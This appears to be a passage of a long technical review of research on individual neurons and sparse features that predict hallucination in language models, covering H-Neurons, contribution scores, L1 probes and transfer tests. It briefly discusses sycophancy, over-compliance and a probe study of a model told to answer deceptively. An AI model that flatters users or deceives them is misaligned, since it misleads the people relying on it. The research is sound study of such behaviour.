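# Individual neurons associated with hallucination and correction behaviour in language models

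## Neurons, sparse features and what counts as hallucination or correction

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Some of that text is fluent but false, which researchers call hallucination. Most explanations concern the training data or the way training rewards confident guesses. In a smaller body of work, researchers examine the network's individual hidden units, called neurons, to find out whether a behaviour such as making up an answer can be traced to a few of them or is spread across the network. The same question applies to correction, when a model drops a wrong statement halfway through and replaces it.

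The question drew more attention in December 2025, when *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that fewer than one neuron in a thousand can predict when a model will state a falsehood, and that amplifying those neurons makes the model more compliant. If these results hold, a developer could monitor a small fraction of a model's neurons to catch false answers, and perhaps reduce their activity to prevent some. But the term "hallucination neuron" combines several claims that each need their own evidence, and the researchers who have tested the idea do not all define hallucination the same way.

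### Inside the feed-forward layer

Current language models are nearly all transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads carry information from one position to another, while feed-forward layers (also called MLPs) work on each position separately. At any depth, the residual stream therefore equals the token's starting vector plus everything that attention and feed-forward layers have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Because these contributions add up, it makes sense to speak of what one component contributed.

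The neurons in this literature sit in the feed-forward layers. Call the vector that enters such a layer x. In the gated design that most current models share, the layer first computes

z = σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x

and then

h = W_down z.

W_gate and W_up are learned matrices with one row per neuron. Multiplying row j of W_gate by x gives neuron j's gate value, which is larger the further x points along that row, and row j of W_up gives its up value in the same way. The function σ is smooth and brings strongly negative numbers close to zero while leaving large positive ones almost unchanged. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, so the activation of neuron j, written z_j, is its up value multiplied by σ of its gate value.

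W_down has one column per neuron. Multiplying it by z amounts to taking each column, scaling it by its neuron's activation and adding up the results:

h = z_1 w_1 + z_2 w_2 + … + z_m w_m,

where w_j is column j and m is the number of neurons in the layer. The layer then adds h to the residual stream (some models rescale it first). Neuron j therefore adds z_j w_j, and nothing else about the neuron reaches later layers. Its output vector w_j stays fixed once training ends. Only z_j varies from token to token, and it can be negative, in which case the neuron pushes the stream the opposite way.

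In a toy case with a three-dimensional stream, suppose the gate number is 2 and the up number is 1.5. If σ is the common SiLU curve, σ(2) is about 1.76, so z_j is about 1.76 × 1.5 = 2.64. If w_j is (0.1, −0.2, 0), the neuron adds roughly (0.26, −0.53, 0). Real layers are much wider. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers of 10,240 neurons each, or 348,160 in total, according to *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026).

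One reason to study neurons rather than single entries of the residual stream is that σ acts on each neuron separately, so the neuron axes matter to the computation. Barez and colleagues contrast this with the residual stream, where no operation singles out any axis, so one could rotate the whole space and adjust the surrounding matrices to match without changing the relevant computation.

### From neurons to sparse features

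A neuron is well defined mathematically, but it need not have a single clear meaning. In a small language model that Anthropic examined, one neuron was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. Anthropic's post *Decomposing Language Models into Understandable Components* describes these uninterpretable neurons as a serious obstacle to understanding a model. A neuron that is active during false answers may also be active in many other contexts.

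The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features (distinguishable properties of its input) than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest possible example, in which a single number, f_1 − f_2, stores two features that are each either 0 or 1. A positive result indicates the first feature and a negative one the second, and the readout fails only when both are present and cancel. If each feature appears independently in one input in a hundred, this happens in one input in ten thousand. Rare features can therefore share a unit with few errors, but the unit then responds to two unrelated features.

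Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis about large language models. Polysemantic neurons alone do not confirm it. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features have orthogonal directions that lie at an angle to the neuron axes, every neuron will respond to both features even though the directions do not overlap.

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to recover cleaner units. An SAE is a second network that someone trains on activations recorded at one place in the model, often the residual stream. Its encoder turns a recorded vector x into a much longer list of numbers f_1, f_2 and so on, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds x from the few that are not:

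x ≈ b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + …

Here each d_i is a learned direction and b a constant vector. In the standard version, training minimises

(squared error of the rebuilt vector) + λ(|f_1| + |f_2| + …).

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes feature activity, weighted by λ. Designers usually fix the length of every d_i at one, because otherwise training could reduce the second term by shrinking each f_i and lengthening d_i to match, without making the features any sparser. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used a later version of SAEs that penalizes the number of active features and sets any feature below a learned threshold to zero.

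The directions d_i are the sparse features, also called "latents". The SAE learns them without labels. People describe a feature afterwards, typically from the passages on which it is most active, and the description can be wrong. The SAE's reconstruction is also imperfect. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026), an SAE with 16,384 features on one layer of Gemma 2 9B failed to reconstruct about a fifth of the signal, measured by squared error.

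The term f_i d_i has the same form as the neuron's z_j w_j, and experimenters can manipulate the two in much the same way. However, the model itself computes z_j w_j, whereas f_i d_i is part of another network's approximation. Researchers disagree about which is the better unit of study, and Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) argue in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that neurons are better units than is usually assumed.

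### The behaviours and their labels

In this research, a hallucination is a fluent answer that is false or unsupported. For example, a model hallucinates if it names Haruki Murakami when asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse.

A model that lacks the information to answer a question may hallucinate, or it may make a knowledge refusal. Ferrando and colleagues define a knowledge refusal as declining to answer because of missing knowledge, rather than because the request is dangerous. For example, a model makes a knowledge refusal if it says it has no record of Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist. Any unit that makes these refusals rarer will tend to make hallucinations more common, even if it carries no information about what is true.

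Compliance with instructions means doing what a request asks, such as giving a two-sentence summary when the user wants one. Gao and colleagues use *over-compliance* to mean satisfying a request at the expense of truth or safety. In one of their examples, a question assumes that cats have feathers, and an over-compliant model describes the feathers. They also propose that hallucination is itself a form of over-compliance, because a user who asks a question expects an answer and the model supplies one. This is a hypothesis about what causes hallucination, and the definition of hallucination does not depend on it.

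Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's opinion because the user holds it. For example, a model gives the right answer to a sum, the user says it looks wrong, and the model apologises and offers a different figure. In self-correction, the model changes its answer without any prompting from the user, as when it writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney, then adds that this is a mistake and the capital is Canberra. The two can look nearly identical, with the same apology and the same change of answer, so a search for units active during self-correction could easily pick up units that respond to the wording of a retraction, whatever prompted it.

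Hallucination is the most studied of these behaviours, but it has no single agreed test. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in factual question answering might accept it as true. Liu and colleagues argue that every use of the word presupposes a reference for what is true, an assumption about what the model could see, and a rule for settling conflicts between sources. They would also restrict the word to errors in the model's picture of the world, excluding cases where a model may register its own uncertainty but has learned to sound confident anyway. These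 cases are hard to distinguish from the output alone, since the wrong answer reads the same either way.

The neuron studies label hallucinations by the model's output, but they use different criteria. Gao and colleagues sampled ten answers to each trivia question and kept only the questions that the model got right all ten times or wrong all ten times, leaving out replies such as "I don't know". Cavus and colleagues also sampled ten answers but counted explicit refusals as incorrect, so a question that the model declined ten times would be labelled a hallucination in their study and excluded from Gao and colleagues'. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, applied the label to many kinds of wrong answer, including misjudging the sentiment of a financial sentence or whether a piece of code has a security flaw. Those are errors, but misclassifying a positive sentence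 as neutral is quite different from inventing a fact. These differences in labelling may explain some of the disagreement between studies about which neurons matter.

### Probes and interventions

The standard tool for finding predictive units is the probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations. The experimenter records activations while the model answers many questions, labels each answer, and fits one weight per unit so that the weighted sum is high for hallucinated answers and low for the rest. Units with large positive weights count as signs of hallucination. Probing does not change the model's behaviour.

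Many studies score their probes by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on the cut-off or on how common hallucinations are in the test set, so an AUROC of 0.8 need not mean that 80% of the probe's classifications are right.

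An experimenter has to change a unit to learn whether it has any effect. Scaling means multiplying a neuron's activation by a factor α while the model generates text, which changes its contribution from z_j w_j to α z_j w_j. Every later layer then computes from the altered residual stream. A factor below 1 suppresses the neuron and a factor above 1 amplifies it. Gao and colleagues used factors from 0 to 3. In the toy case above, α = 3 changes the neuron's contribution to about (0.79, −1.58, 0). Setting α to 0, called ablation, removes the contribution. Tiwari and colleagues did the equivalent for a sparse feature by subtracting f_i d_i from the residual stream.

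Steering works differently. The experimenter adds a chosen direction to the residual stream,

x → x + α d,

whatever the input happens to be. Scaling does nothing at a token where the unit is silent, but steering can put a signal where there was none, and at a strength the model may never produce unaided. Ferrando and colleagues used pushes about twice as long as the residual vector itself. A result of that kind establishes what a direction can make the model do. It is weaker evidence about what the direction does in ordinary use.

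Any large enough disturbance will change the output, so a convincing intervention needs a comparison with random units treated the same way and a check that the model still writes sensibly. Without that check, a fall in false answers might only mean that the model has stopped answering.

### Prediction, causal effect and localisation

Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from a feature being statistically present in the activations up to an explanation that predicts behaviour it was not fitted to. Three broader categories are enough for the evidence on single neurons. *Prediction* means that a unit's activity carries information about whether the behaviour occurs, and a good probe score on new data supports it. *Causal effect* means that changing the unit changes the behaviour by more than changing random units does. *Localisation* means that these particular units,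 rather than many interchangeable ones, carry the behaviour. Localisation requires much more evidence. Other units should do clearly worse, and a repeated search should find roughly the same set.

Tiwari and colleagues tested whether features that predict truth also affect a model's answers. They used a probe that tells true statements from false ones in Gemma 2 9B when the model is instructed to answer deceptively. They ranked sparse features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to each. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top features. Removing 16 features that ranked high in both flipped 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

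Repeating the test on five resamples of the data narrowed the gap to 10.5% against 5.9%, so the features that only the probe favoured still had a weak effect. At the 16-feature setting, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False", so the features that mattered gave control over which word the model produced but did not make it more truthful.

A poor probe score also doesn't prove that a unit has no effect on the model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) covers image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping in activations from another image flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the network that represent the objects, but the same kind of swap there had no effect on the answer.

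Changing a behaviour by intervening on part of a model also does not show that the behaviour is localised there. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding one direction to the residual stream reliably changed which language a model wrote in, but removing that direction did not erase the model's information about which language it was using, and the layers where steering worked best varied between models. Barez and colleagues warn similarly that finding one direction that steers refusals does not rule out others. Cavus and colleagues apply the point to hallucination neurons, arguing that a set of neurons can predict and even influence a behaviour while being only a sample from a larger group of near-duplicates.

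A neuron can predict hallucination even when both of the other claims about it are false, as an invented example shows. A model answers 100 questions about medieval people and 100 about modern ones, getting 80 of the medieval questions and 20 of the modern ones wrong. Neuron 512 has an activation of 1 on medieval questions and 0 on modern ones. For a wrong answer and a right answer picked at random, the probability that the neuron is on for the wrong one and off for the right one is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The probability that it is in the same state for both is 0.32. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, and many people would call it a decent hallucination detector.

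Setting neuron 512 to zero leaves the model getting the same 100 questions wrong, because the neuron's output vector only makes archaic spellings of names a little more likely. The neuron therefore has no causal effect on the errors. The behaviour is not located in the neuron either. The model goes wrong because its training text held little about medieval people, and this gap shows up across many layers. Thirty other neurons that respond to monks, castles or Latin would have scored nearly as well.

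Suppose instead that neuron 512 and those thirty others each push the model slightly towards giving a name and away from answering "I don't know". Zeroing ten of them would then reduce the number of wrong answers, while zeroing ten random neurons from elsewhere would not. That effect is causal and might well be useful to a developer. But any other ten of the thirty-one would have worked about as well, and a second search on new questions could easily return a different ten.

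## Predicting hallucination from a small set of neurons

Gao and colleagues measured how much each feed-forward neuron contributes while a model answers trivia questions, then fitted a classifier with a penalty that pushes it to use few neurons. They call the neurons with positive weight in this classifier H-Neurons. How these neurons relate to hallucination depends a good deal on which answers the researchers compared and how they labelled the tokens.

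### Choosing and labelling the answers

The questions come from TriviaQA, a public collection of general-knowledge questions with short answers. Gao and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, then kept 1,000 questions that the model got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time. They sampled with enough randomness that an unsure model would vary its answers, so this filter removes most lucky guesses. A model with a 50% chance of answering correctly would get all ten right on only about one question in a thousand.

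The two groups probably differ in more than the truth of the answers, though. Questions that a model always gets right will tend to concern well-known people and places, and those it always gets wrong will tend to concern obscure ones. A neuron that responds to unfamiliar names would therefore separate the groups well. The ten wrong answers to a question also need not agree with each other, so the filter finds questions where the model lacks the answer, not necessarily ones where it holds a false belief. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, argue that internal states in general mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, and only secondarily whether its output is true. The TriviaQA data fit that explanation as well as they fit one based on truth.

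Most tokens in a reply contain no factual claim. In "The answer is Sydney", only the last word can be false. Gao and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o mark the words that carry the answer. For each reply, they averaged every neuron's contribution score (explained below) over the answer tokens, and separately over all other tokens. The 2,000 replies thus give 4,000 training examples, each a list with one number per neuron.

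Only the 1,000 examples from the answer tokens of false replies count as positive. The other 3,000 are negative, including the remaining tokens of the false replies. Three invented neurons show why this might help:

| Invented neuron | Answer tokens, false replies | Answer tokens, true replies | Other tokens, false replies | Other tokens, true replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active on any name | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
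| Active throughout replies to obscure questions | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Active on false answers | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

If the classifier only had to tell false answers from true ones, the name neuron would be useless and the other two would be equally good. Once the other tokens also count as negatives, the false-answer neuron becomes the better choice, because the obscure-question neuron has the same high score on positive and negative examples. However, the labels can't separate the false-answer neuron from a neuron active only on obscure *names*, which would have exactly the same row.

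One formula in the paper reverses these labels, assigning 1 to the answer tokens of true replies. This is almost certainly an error, because Gao and colleagues state in the text that false answers are the positive class and treat the classifier's output as the probability of a hallucination. If the formula were correct, neurons with positive weights would be markers of true answers.

### The contribution score

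A neuron with a large activation can still have little effect if its output vector is short. Gao and colleagues therefore took the length of what the neuron adds and divided it by the length of the whole layer's output. In the notation used earlier, where neuron j adds z_j w_j to a layer output h, the contribution score at one token is

CETT_j = ‖z_j w_j‖ / ‖h‖ = |z_j| ‖w_j‖ / ‖h‖,

and the double bars mean the length of a vector. Suppose the activation is 2, the output vector has length 0.5 and the layer's output has length 10. The neuron adds a vector of length 2 × 0.5 = 1, and its score is 1/10 = 0.1. Another neuron in the same layer with an activation of 8 but an output vector of length 0.05 would score only 0.04.

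CETT stands for "cumulative errors of tail truncation". Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) devised it in *ReLU² Wins* to measure the error caused by skipping neurons that contribute little, which saves computation. It adds up the outputs of all the neurons below some threshold and divides the length of that sum by the length of the layer's output. In Llama 2 7B, skipping the weakest 70% of neurons at each token gave an error of about 0.2 and lowered benchmark performance by about 1%. Gao and colleagues apply the same ratio to one neuron at a time, so it is no longer cumulative. Vaddi and Vaddi expand the abbreviation as "Contribution Estimation Through Token-level Traits", and their formula leaves out the division by the layer's output and keeps the sign of the activation. Papers that report CETT features may therefore have measured somewhat different things.

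The score ignores direction, so an activation of −2 would also give 0.1. The score is the same whether the neuron reinforces or opposes the rest of the layer, and whether its output vector makes a name or "I don't know" more likely. A neuron with high scores during false answers could be promoting them, opposing them too weakly to prevent them, or doing something unrelated.

Gao and colleagues describe the ratio as the fraction of the information flow attributable to a neuron. That seems too strong, because fractions of a whole should add up to one and these scores need not. If 100 neurons each add a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others, the layer's output has length 10 and each neuron scores 0.1, so the scores add up to 10. A single score can exceed 1 when neurons cancel each other out. A neuron's score also doubles if the layer's total output halves while the neuron's own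 contribution stays the same, so a classifier could be detecting a drop in the layer's total output.

The choice of measure seems to matter little for detection. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) trained probes on four models answering medical questions, using contribution scores in one version and the plain gate output σ(W_gate x) in another. For a given model and token position, the best AUROCs of the two versions never differed by more than about 0.005. But the two measures ranked almost entirely different neurons at the top. In the strongest layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two lists of the 50 most predictive neurons shared only four, and in BioMistral-7B they shared one. The neurons a study identifies therefore depend partly on the measure it uses.

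### Selecting neurons with an L1 penalty

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 in total, and the training set has 4,000 examples. With so many more weights than examples, an unrestrained classifier can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. Gao and colleagues restrained it with L1-regularised logistic regression. For an example with contribution scores x_i, the classifier's probability of hallucination is

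p_i = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·x_i)),

where θ holds one weight per neuron and θ·x_i is the weighted sum of the scores. Training chooses the weights that minimise

L(θ) = −Σ_i [ y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i) ] + λ Σ_j |θ_j|.

Here y_i is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. The first sum penalises confident mistakes. A predicted probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to this sum if the answer was a hallucination and 2.30 if it was not. The second sum, the L1 penalty, adds λ times the absolute value of each neuron's weight.

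The L1 penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, and the reason is simple enough to work through. When neuron j has zero weight, the data pull its weight away from zero with strength

Σ_i (y_i − p_i) x_ij,

where x_ij is its score on example i. Any move away from zero costs λ per unit, so the weight stays at zero unless the pull is larger than λ in size. At the start every weight is zero and every p_i is 0.5. For the false-answer neuron in the table above, the positive examples contribute 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.10 = 50 and the negative ones take away 3,000 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 30, which leaves a pull of +20. For each of the other two neurons the same sum comes to −20. With λ = 10 the false-answer neuron would start to receive positive weight. With λ = 25 all three would stay at zero. A penalty on squared weights works differently, because it costs almost nothing near zero, so nearly every neuron ends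 up with some small weight.

Once one neuron has received weight, the predicted probabilities move towards the labels and the pull on any similar neuron shrinks. The weight of a near-duplicate may then stay at zero, so the method keeps a more or less arbitrary member of any group of closely correlated neurons, as Cavus and colleagues stress. If two neurons follow the same pattern but one has scores ten times smaller, the pull on that neuron is also ten times smaller. Unless the scores are first put on a common scale, the penalty therefore favours neurons that make large contributions.

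Gao and colleagues chose λ by trying a range of values and maximising the sum of the classifier's accuracy on held-out data and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. They included the TriviaQA term to keep out neurons that the model needs for ordinary language. This is sensible, but it means they selected the neurons partly for being harmless to suppress. So if the model still answers trivia well with them suppressed, that is not independent evidence that these neurons are separate from its general abilities.

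The choice of λ also determines how many neurons the probe selects. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gao and colleagues selected about 0.02 neurons per thousand, or roughly 9 of 458,752, although their headline figure of less than 0.1% would have allowed up to 458. Vankadaru and colleagues fitted an L1 probe to a single layer of the same model, using about 21,000 medical questions, and it kept 3,046 of 14,336 neurons. The two studies used different questions and different amounts of data, and more data can support more non-zero weights. Still, neither count establishes how many hallucination neurons the model contains.

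Gao and colleagues count only positively weighted neurons as H-Neurons, but the classifier they tested also uses negative weights. Without them, it would assign every answer a probability of at least 0.5, because contribution scores are never negative and the formula for p_i contains no constant term. In practice, software often adds a constant, which may also help bring probabilities below 0.5. Cavus and colleagues counted every neuron with a non-zero weight, so their totals are not strictly comparable with those of Gao and colleagues.

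Later, *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) used the same contribution score to look for neurons linked to errors in invented references in Qwen2.5-32B, which has about 1.77 million feed-forward neurons. Because a single L1 fit can select neurons arbitrarily, the paper changed the selection step in two ways. It replaced the L1 penalty with an elastic net, which adds a penalty on squared weights so that the classifier can spread weight across correlated neurons. It also used stability selection, which refits the classifier on many subsamples and keeps only the neurons that recur.

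### How well the selected neurons predict

Gao and colleagues tested the classifier under harder conditions than they used in training. They sampled one answer to each question, without requiring ten consistent ones, and kept equal numbers of true and false answers. The classifier received scores from the answer tokens only. The test questions came from TriviaQA, NQ-Open (questions people have asked on the web), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and a set of questions about nonexistent entities.

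Across six models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families, the classifiers generally predicted hallucinations well on these sets. Cavus and colleagues put the original accuracy advantage at about 15 percentage points on both TriviaQA and BioASQ, and 11 on NQ-Open. The BioASQ figure is the most informative because a classifier that had only learned quirks of trivia questions should have done much worse on biomedical ones.

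The clearest failure was Llama-3.1-8B on invented entities, where accuracy was 43.1%. If that test set was half hallucinations, like the others, this is below chance, and the classifier flagged faithful replies about 14 percentage points more often than hallucinated ones. A badly placed cut-off alone can't explain this, because a classifier that puts every reply on the same side of the cut-off still gets 50%.

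A likelier explanation is that the task itself changes, though nobody seems to have tested this. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark that Gao and colleagues cite for this kind of question, asks models about such things as a non-existent Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. It counts any information the model supplies as a hallucination, so the faithful reply is a refusal. But the classifier's training data contained no refusals, because Gao and colleagues had left them out of the wrong answers and a refusal cannot be a correct one. The classifier had learned to separate wrong answers from right ones, and now had to separate answers from refusals, which don't contain answer tokens in the ordinary sense. Llama-3.1-8B is also unusually prone to refusing. In *HalluLens*, it declined 83% of short questions that did have answers in Wikipedia, compared with 8% for Mistral-7B.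 Any effect of refusals on the contribution scores would therefore presumably be larger for Llama than for most models.

Other groups have repeated the basic finding. Vaddi and Vaddi trained L1 probes on TriviaQA answers from five models, three of them from families outside the original six, and got AUROCs between 0.805 (Llama-3.1-8B) and 0.902 (Phi-3.5-mini), although the probes lost most of their power on other kinds of task. Cavus and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each of three question sets in Gemma 3 4B:

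| Question set | Neurons with non-zero weight | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 9 | 0.811 | 0.712 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 0.974 | 0.916 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 0.628 | 0.629 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on hallucinated answers and the accuracy on correct ones. The BioASQ result is strong for eight neurons, but some of it may come from the labels. Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as incorrect, and a refusal to answer a biomedical question is probably easier to detect than a wrong answer. The NQ-Open result is weak. They also followed the original design more closely by applying the TriviaQA probe to the other two sets, where it scored 0.868 on BioASQ and 0.721 on NQ-Open.

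Figures like these can make a detector of false answers seem more useful than it would be in practice, where true and false answers are rarely equal in number. Vankadaru and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.863 with Llama-3.1-8B, which got about 21% of their medical questions wrong. When they set the cut-off to catch 90% of the wrong answers, only 41% of the flagged answers were wrong. That is about twice the base rate, which could be useful for deciding which answers to check but would be a poor basis for blocking answers automatically.

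### What the random-neuron baseline rules out

Gao and colleagues compare their classifier with a baseline built on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The classifier built on the selected neurons does better, which rules out the possibility that any handful of neurons would have done as well, or that the test sets were so easy that the choice of neurons didn't matter.

A random set of so few neurons is a weak baseline, though. Zhang and colleagues found that most neurons contribute very little at any given token. If the weakest 70% are negligible, as in their Llama 2 measurements, nine random neurons will include on average fewer than three that contribute much. A stricter baseline would draw random neurons whose average contributions are similar to those of the selected nine. An even stricter test would delete the selected nine, repeat the selection and measure how well the next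 nine predict hallucination. If they did nearly as well, the first nine would still be good predictors, but there would be no reason to single them out.

The evaluation protocol Gao and colleagues describe doesn't include a probe on all the neurons, so it doesn't show how much of the available signal the small set captures. Vankadaru and colleagues made this comparison within single layers. They ranked neurons by how well each one alone separates right from wrong answers, then trained probes on the best k neurons, on k random neurons and on the entire layer. The best neurons had a clear advantage only when k was below about 50, and by about 300 the random sets performed about as well. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe on selected neurons scored 0.863, the probe on 500 random neurons scored 0.859, and the probe on the full layer of 14,336 scored 0.815.

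The full layer contains at least as much information as 500 of its neurons, so the larger probe probably scored lower because it overfitted, and a stronger penalty might have closed the gap. The comparison between selected and random neurons is more important, and it suggests that the signal is spread widely through the layer. If so, nine well-chosen neurons can be a small sample of that signal without being its source.

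The medical results are harder to interpret because Vankadaru and colleagues pooled four question sets on which the models' error rates differed greatly. Meditron-7B, for example, got 74% of the questions in one set wrong and under 5% in another. Going by the published counts, a detector based only on which set a question came from would score an AUROC of about 0.77 for that model, close to the actual probe's 0.796. Within the two largest sets, the Meditron probe scored only 0.61 and 0.58. For this model, then, the success of random neurons may show little more than that they can tell one style of question from another.

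The evidence from Llama-3.1-8B is much stronger. By the same calculation, knowing only the question set would give a score of about 0.67, well below the 0.859 that random neurons achieved. The model's probes also scored between 0.785 and 0.974 when trained and tested within a single set. The evidence for a widely spread signal therefore comes mostly from this one model, which is among those that Gao and colleagues studied.

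A random-neuron baseline also can't show whether predicting hallucination requires looking inside the model, since the model's output probabilities already carry some information about its errors. For Llama-3.1-8B, Vankadaru and colleagues got 0.764 from the probability the model assigned to its own tokens, against 0.863 from the probe. The activations therefore seem to add information, although some of that margin could again come from the probe recognising the question set. For BioMistral-7B the gap was smaller, 0.736 against 0.808.

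### Whether pretraining creates these neurons

Pretraining teaches a base model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and instruction tuning then trains it to respond to requests. Gao and colleagues concluded that H-Neurons arise during pretraining, and they offer two kinds of evidence.

In one analysis, the researchers applied the classifiers they had trained on instruction-tuned models, unchanged, to the corresponding base models. A base model continues text and does not naturally answer questions, so they ended each prompt with "Answer:" and cut the output at the first line break. They reported AUROC instead of accuracy because instruction tuning can shift the general level of the activations and make the original classification threshold useless. The AUROC was above 0.5 for all six models on all three question-answering sets, and above 0.86 on TriviaQA for the Mistral models.

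This is good evidence that the predictive signal exists before instruction tuning, but weaker evidence about these particular neurons. Instruction tuning starts from the base model's weights, so a classifier built on other predictive neurons might well work on the base model too. A more demanding test would repeat the selection from scratch on the base model and count how many of the same neurons are selected. Even then, the overlap would need careful interpretation, because an L1 penalty chooses rather arbitrarily among similar neurons.

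In the other analysis, Gao and colleagues compared each neuron's weights (its row of W_up and its output vector) before and after instruction tuning. They measured the change in each vector by cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the old vector and the new one. The distance is 0 for a vector that has not turned and about 0.015 for one that has turned by 10 degrees. They standardised the two distances, averaged them and ranked all the neurons from 0 (changed most) to 1 (changed least). If H-Neurons were typical, their average rank would be about 0.5. In Mistral-Small it was about 0.97, and in the Gemma and Llama models it was above 0.58.

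The Mistral-Small result is striking, but 0.58 is not far from the 0.5 expected by chance. In a model with only nine such neurons, an average rank above 0.58 would occur by chance about one time in five. Gao and colleagues report that the tendency is statistically significant in the Gemma and Llama models, so either the smaller sets had higher ranks or the significance comes from their separate test on the raw similarities. Either way, the effect varies a lot between models.

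The measure also leaves out W_gate. A neuron's gate value largely determines when it is active, so instruction tuning could change a neuron's behaviour through its gate weights without affecting its rank. It could also do this by altering only the earlier layers that supply the neuron's input.

The selection method may be partly responsible for the high ranks. A change of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one. If tuning adds a vector of length 0.1 at right angles to a weight vector, the weight vector turns by nearly 6 degrees if its length is 1, but only about 3 degrees if its length is 2. The contribution score is proportional to the length of the output vector, and the L1 penalty tends to favour neurons with large scores, so H-Neurons may have longer output vectors than most. Comparing them with other neurons whose output vectors have similar lengths would show whether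 H-Neurons are still unusually stable.

Behavioural evidence loosely supports Gao and colleagues' conclusion. Chen and colleagues asked a base model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and its instruction-tuned version to produce academic references from memory. When they requested 15 references at a time, the base model got 10.3% of author lists right and the tuned one 9.1%, and accuracy on every other part of the reference differed by at most 2.5 percentage points. With five references at a time, the differences were larger, up to about six points for the publication venue, and did not all favour the same model. In this model, then, instruction tuning did not introduce this kind of fabrication. But later training can make it worse. A version of Qwen2.5-14B that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model produced fully correct references 0.4% of the time, compared with 2.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned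 version.

Gao and colleagues also attribute the neurons to the pretraining objective. They argue that next-token prediction rewards fluent continuations whether or not they are true, so a model learns to supply an answer even when it has none. This may explain why base models make things up, but neither of their analyses tests it. Both compare a finished base model with its tuned version, and neither follows the neurons during pretraining or varies the objective. A base model also has to represent how familiar a name is in order to predict text about it well. Neurons that do this would be present before tuning and would predict wrong answers to trivia questions, even if the model had no tendency towards compliance.

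## Whether the same neurons are found again on other data

Gao and colleagues selected their neurons using trivia questions and found that the classifier also worked on web and biomedical questions. They concluded that the neurons reflect general patterns of hallucination rather than quirks of one dataset. The classifier consists of a list of neurons and a weight for each. Researchers testing it on new data can reuse both, reuse only the list, or repeat the search for neurons, but only a new search directly tests whether the same neurons are selected again. Other researchers have since tried all three, and their results seem to conflict. One pair reports that hallucination neurons do not generalise, while another group finds that probes transfer between datasets even where the selected neurons differ.

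### Transfer between six kinds of task

In April 2026, Vaddi and Vaddi published the broadest test of unchanged classifiers. They took 1,000 questions from each of six datasets and fitted a separate L1 classifier to each dataset in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They then scored every classifier on held-out questions from all six datasets. These are the AUROCs averaged over the five models, with the form of the answer in brackets:

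| Trained on | General | Law | Finance | Science | Morality | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (free text) | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Law (five options) | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Finance (three labels) | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science (four options) | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
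| Morality (two labels) | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
| Code (two labels) | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

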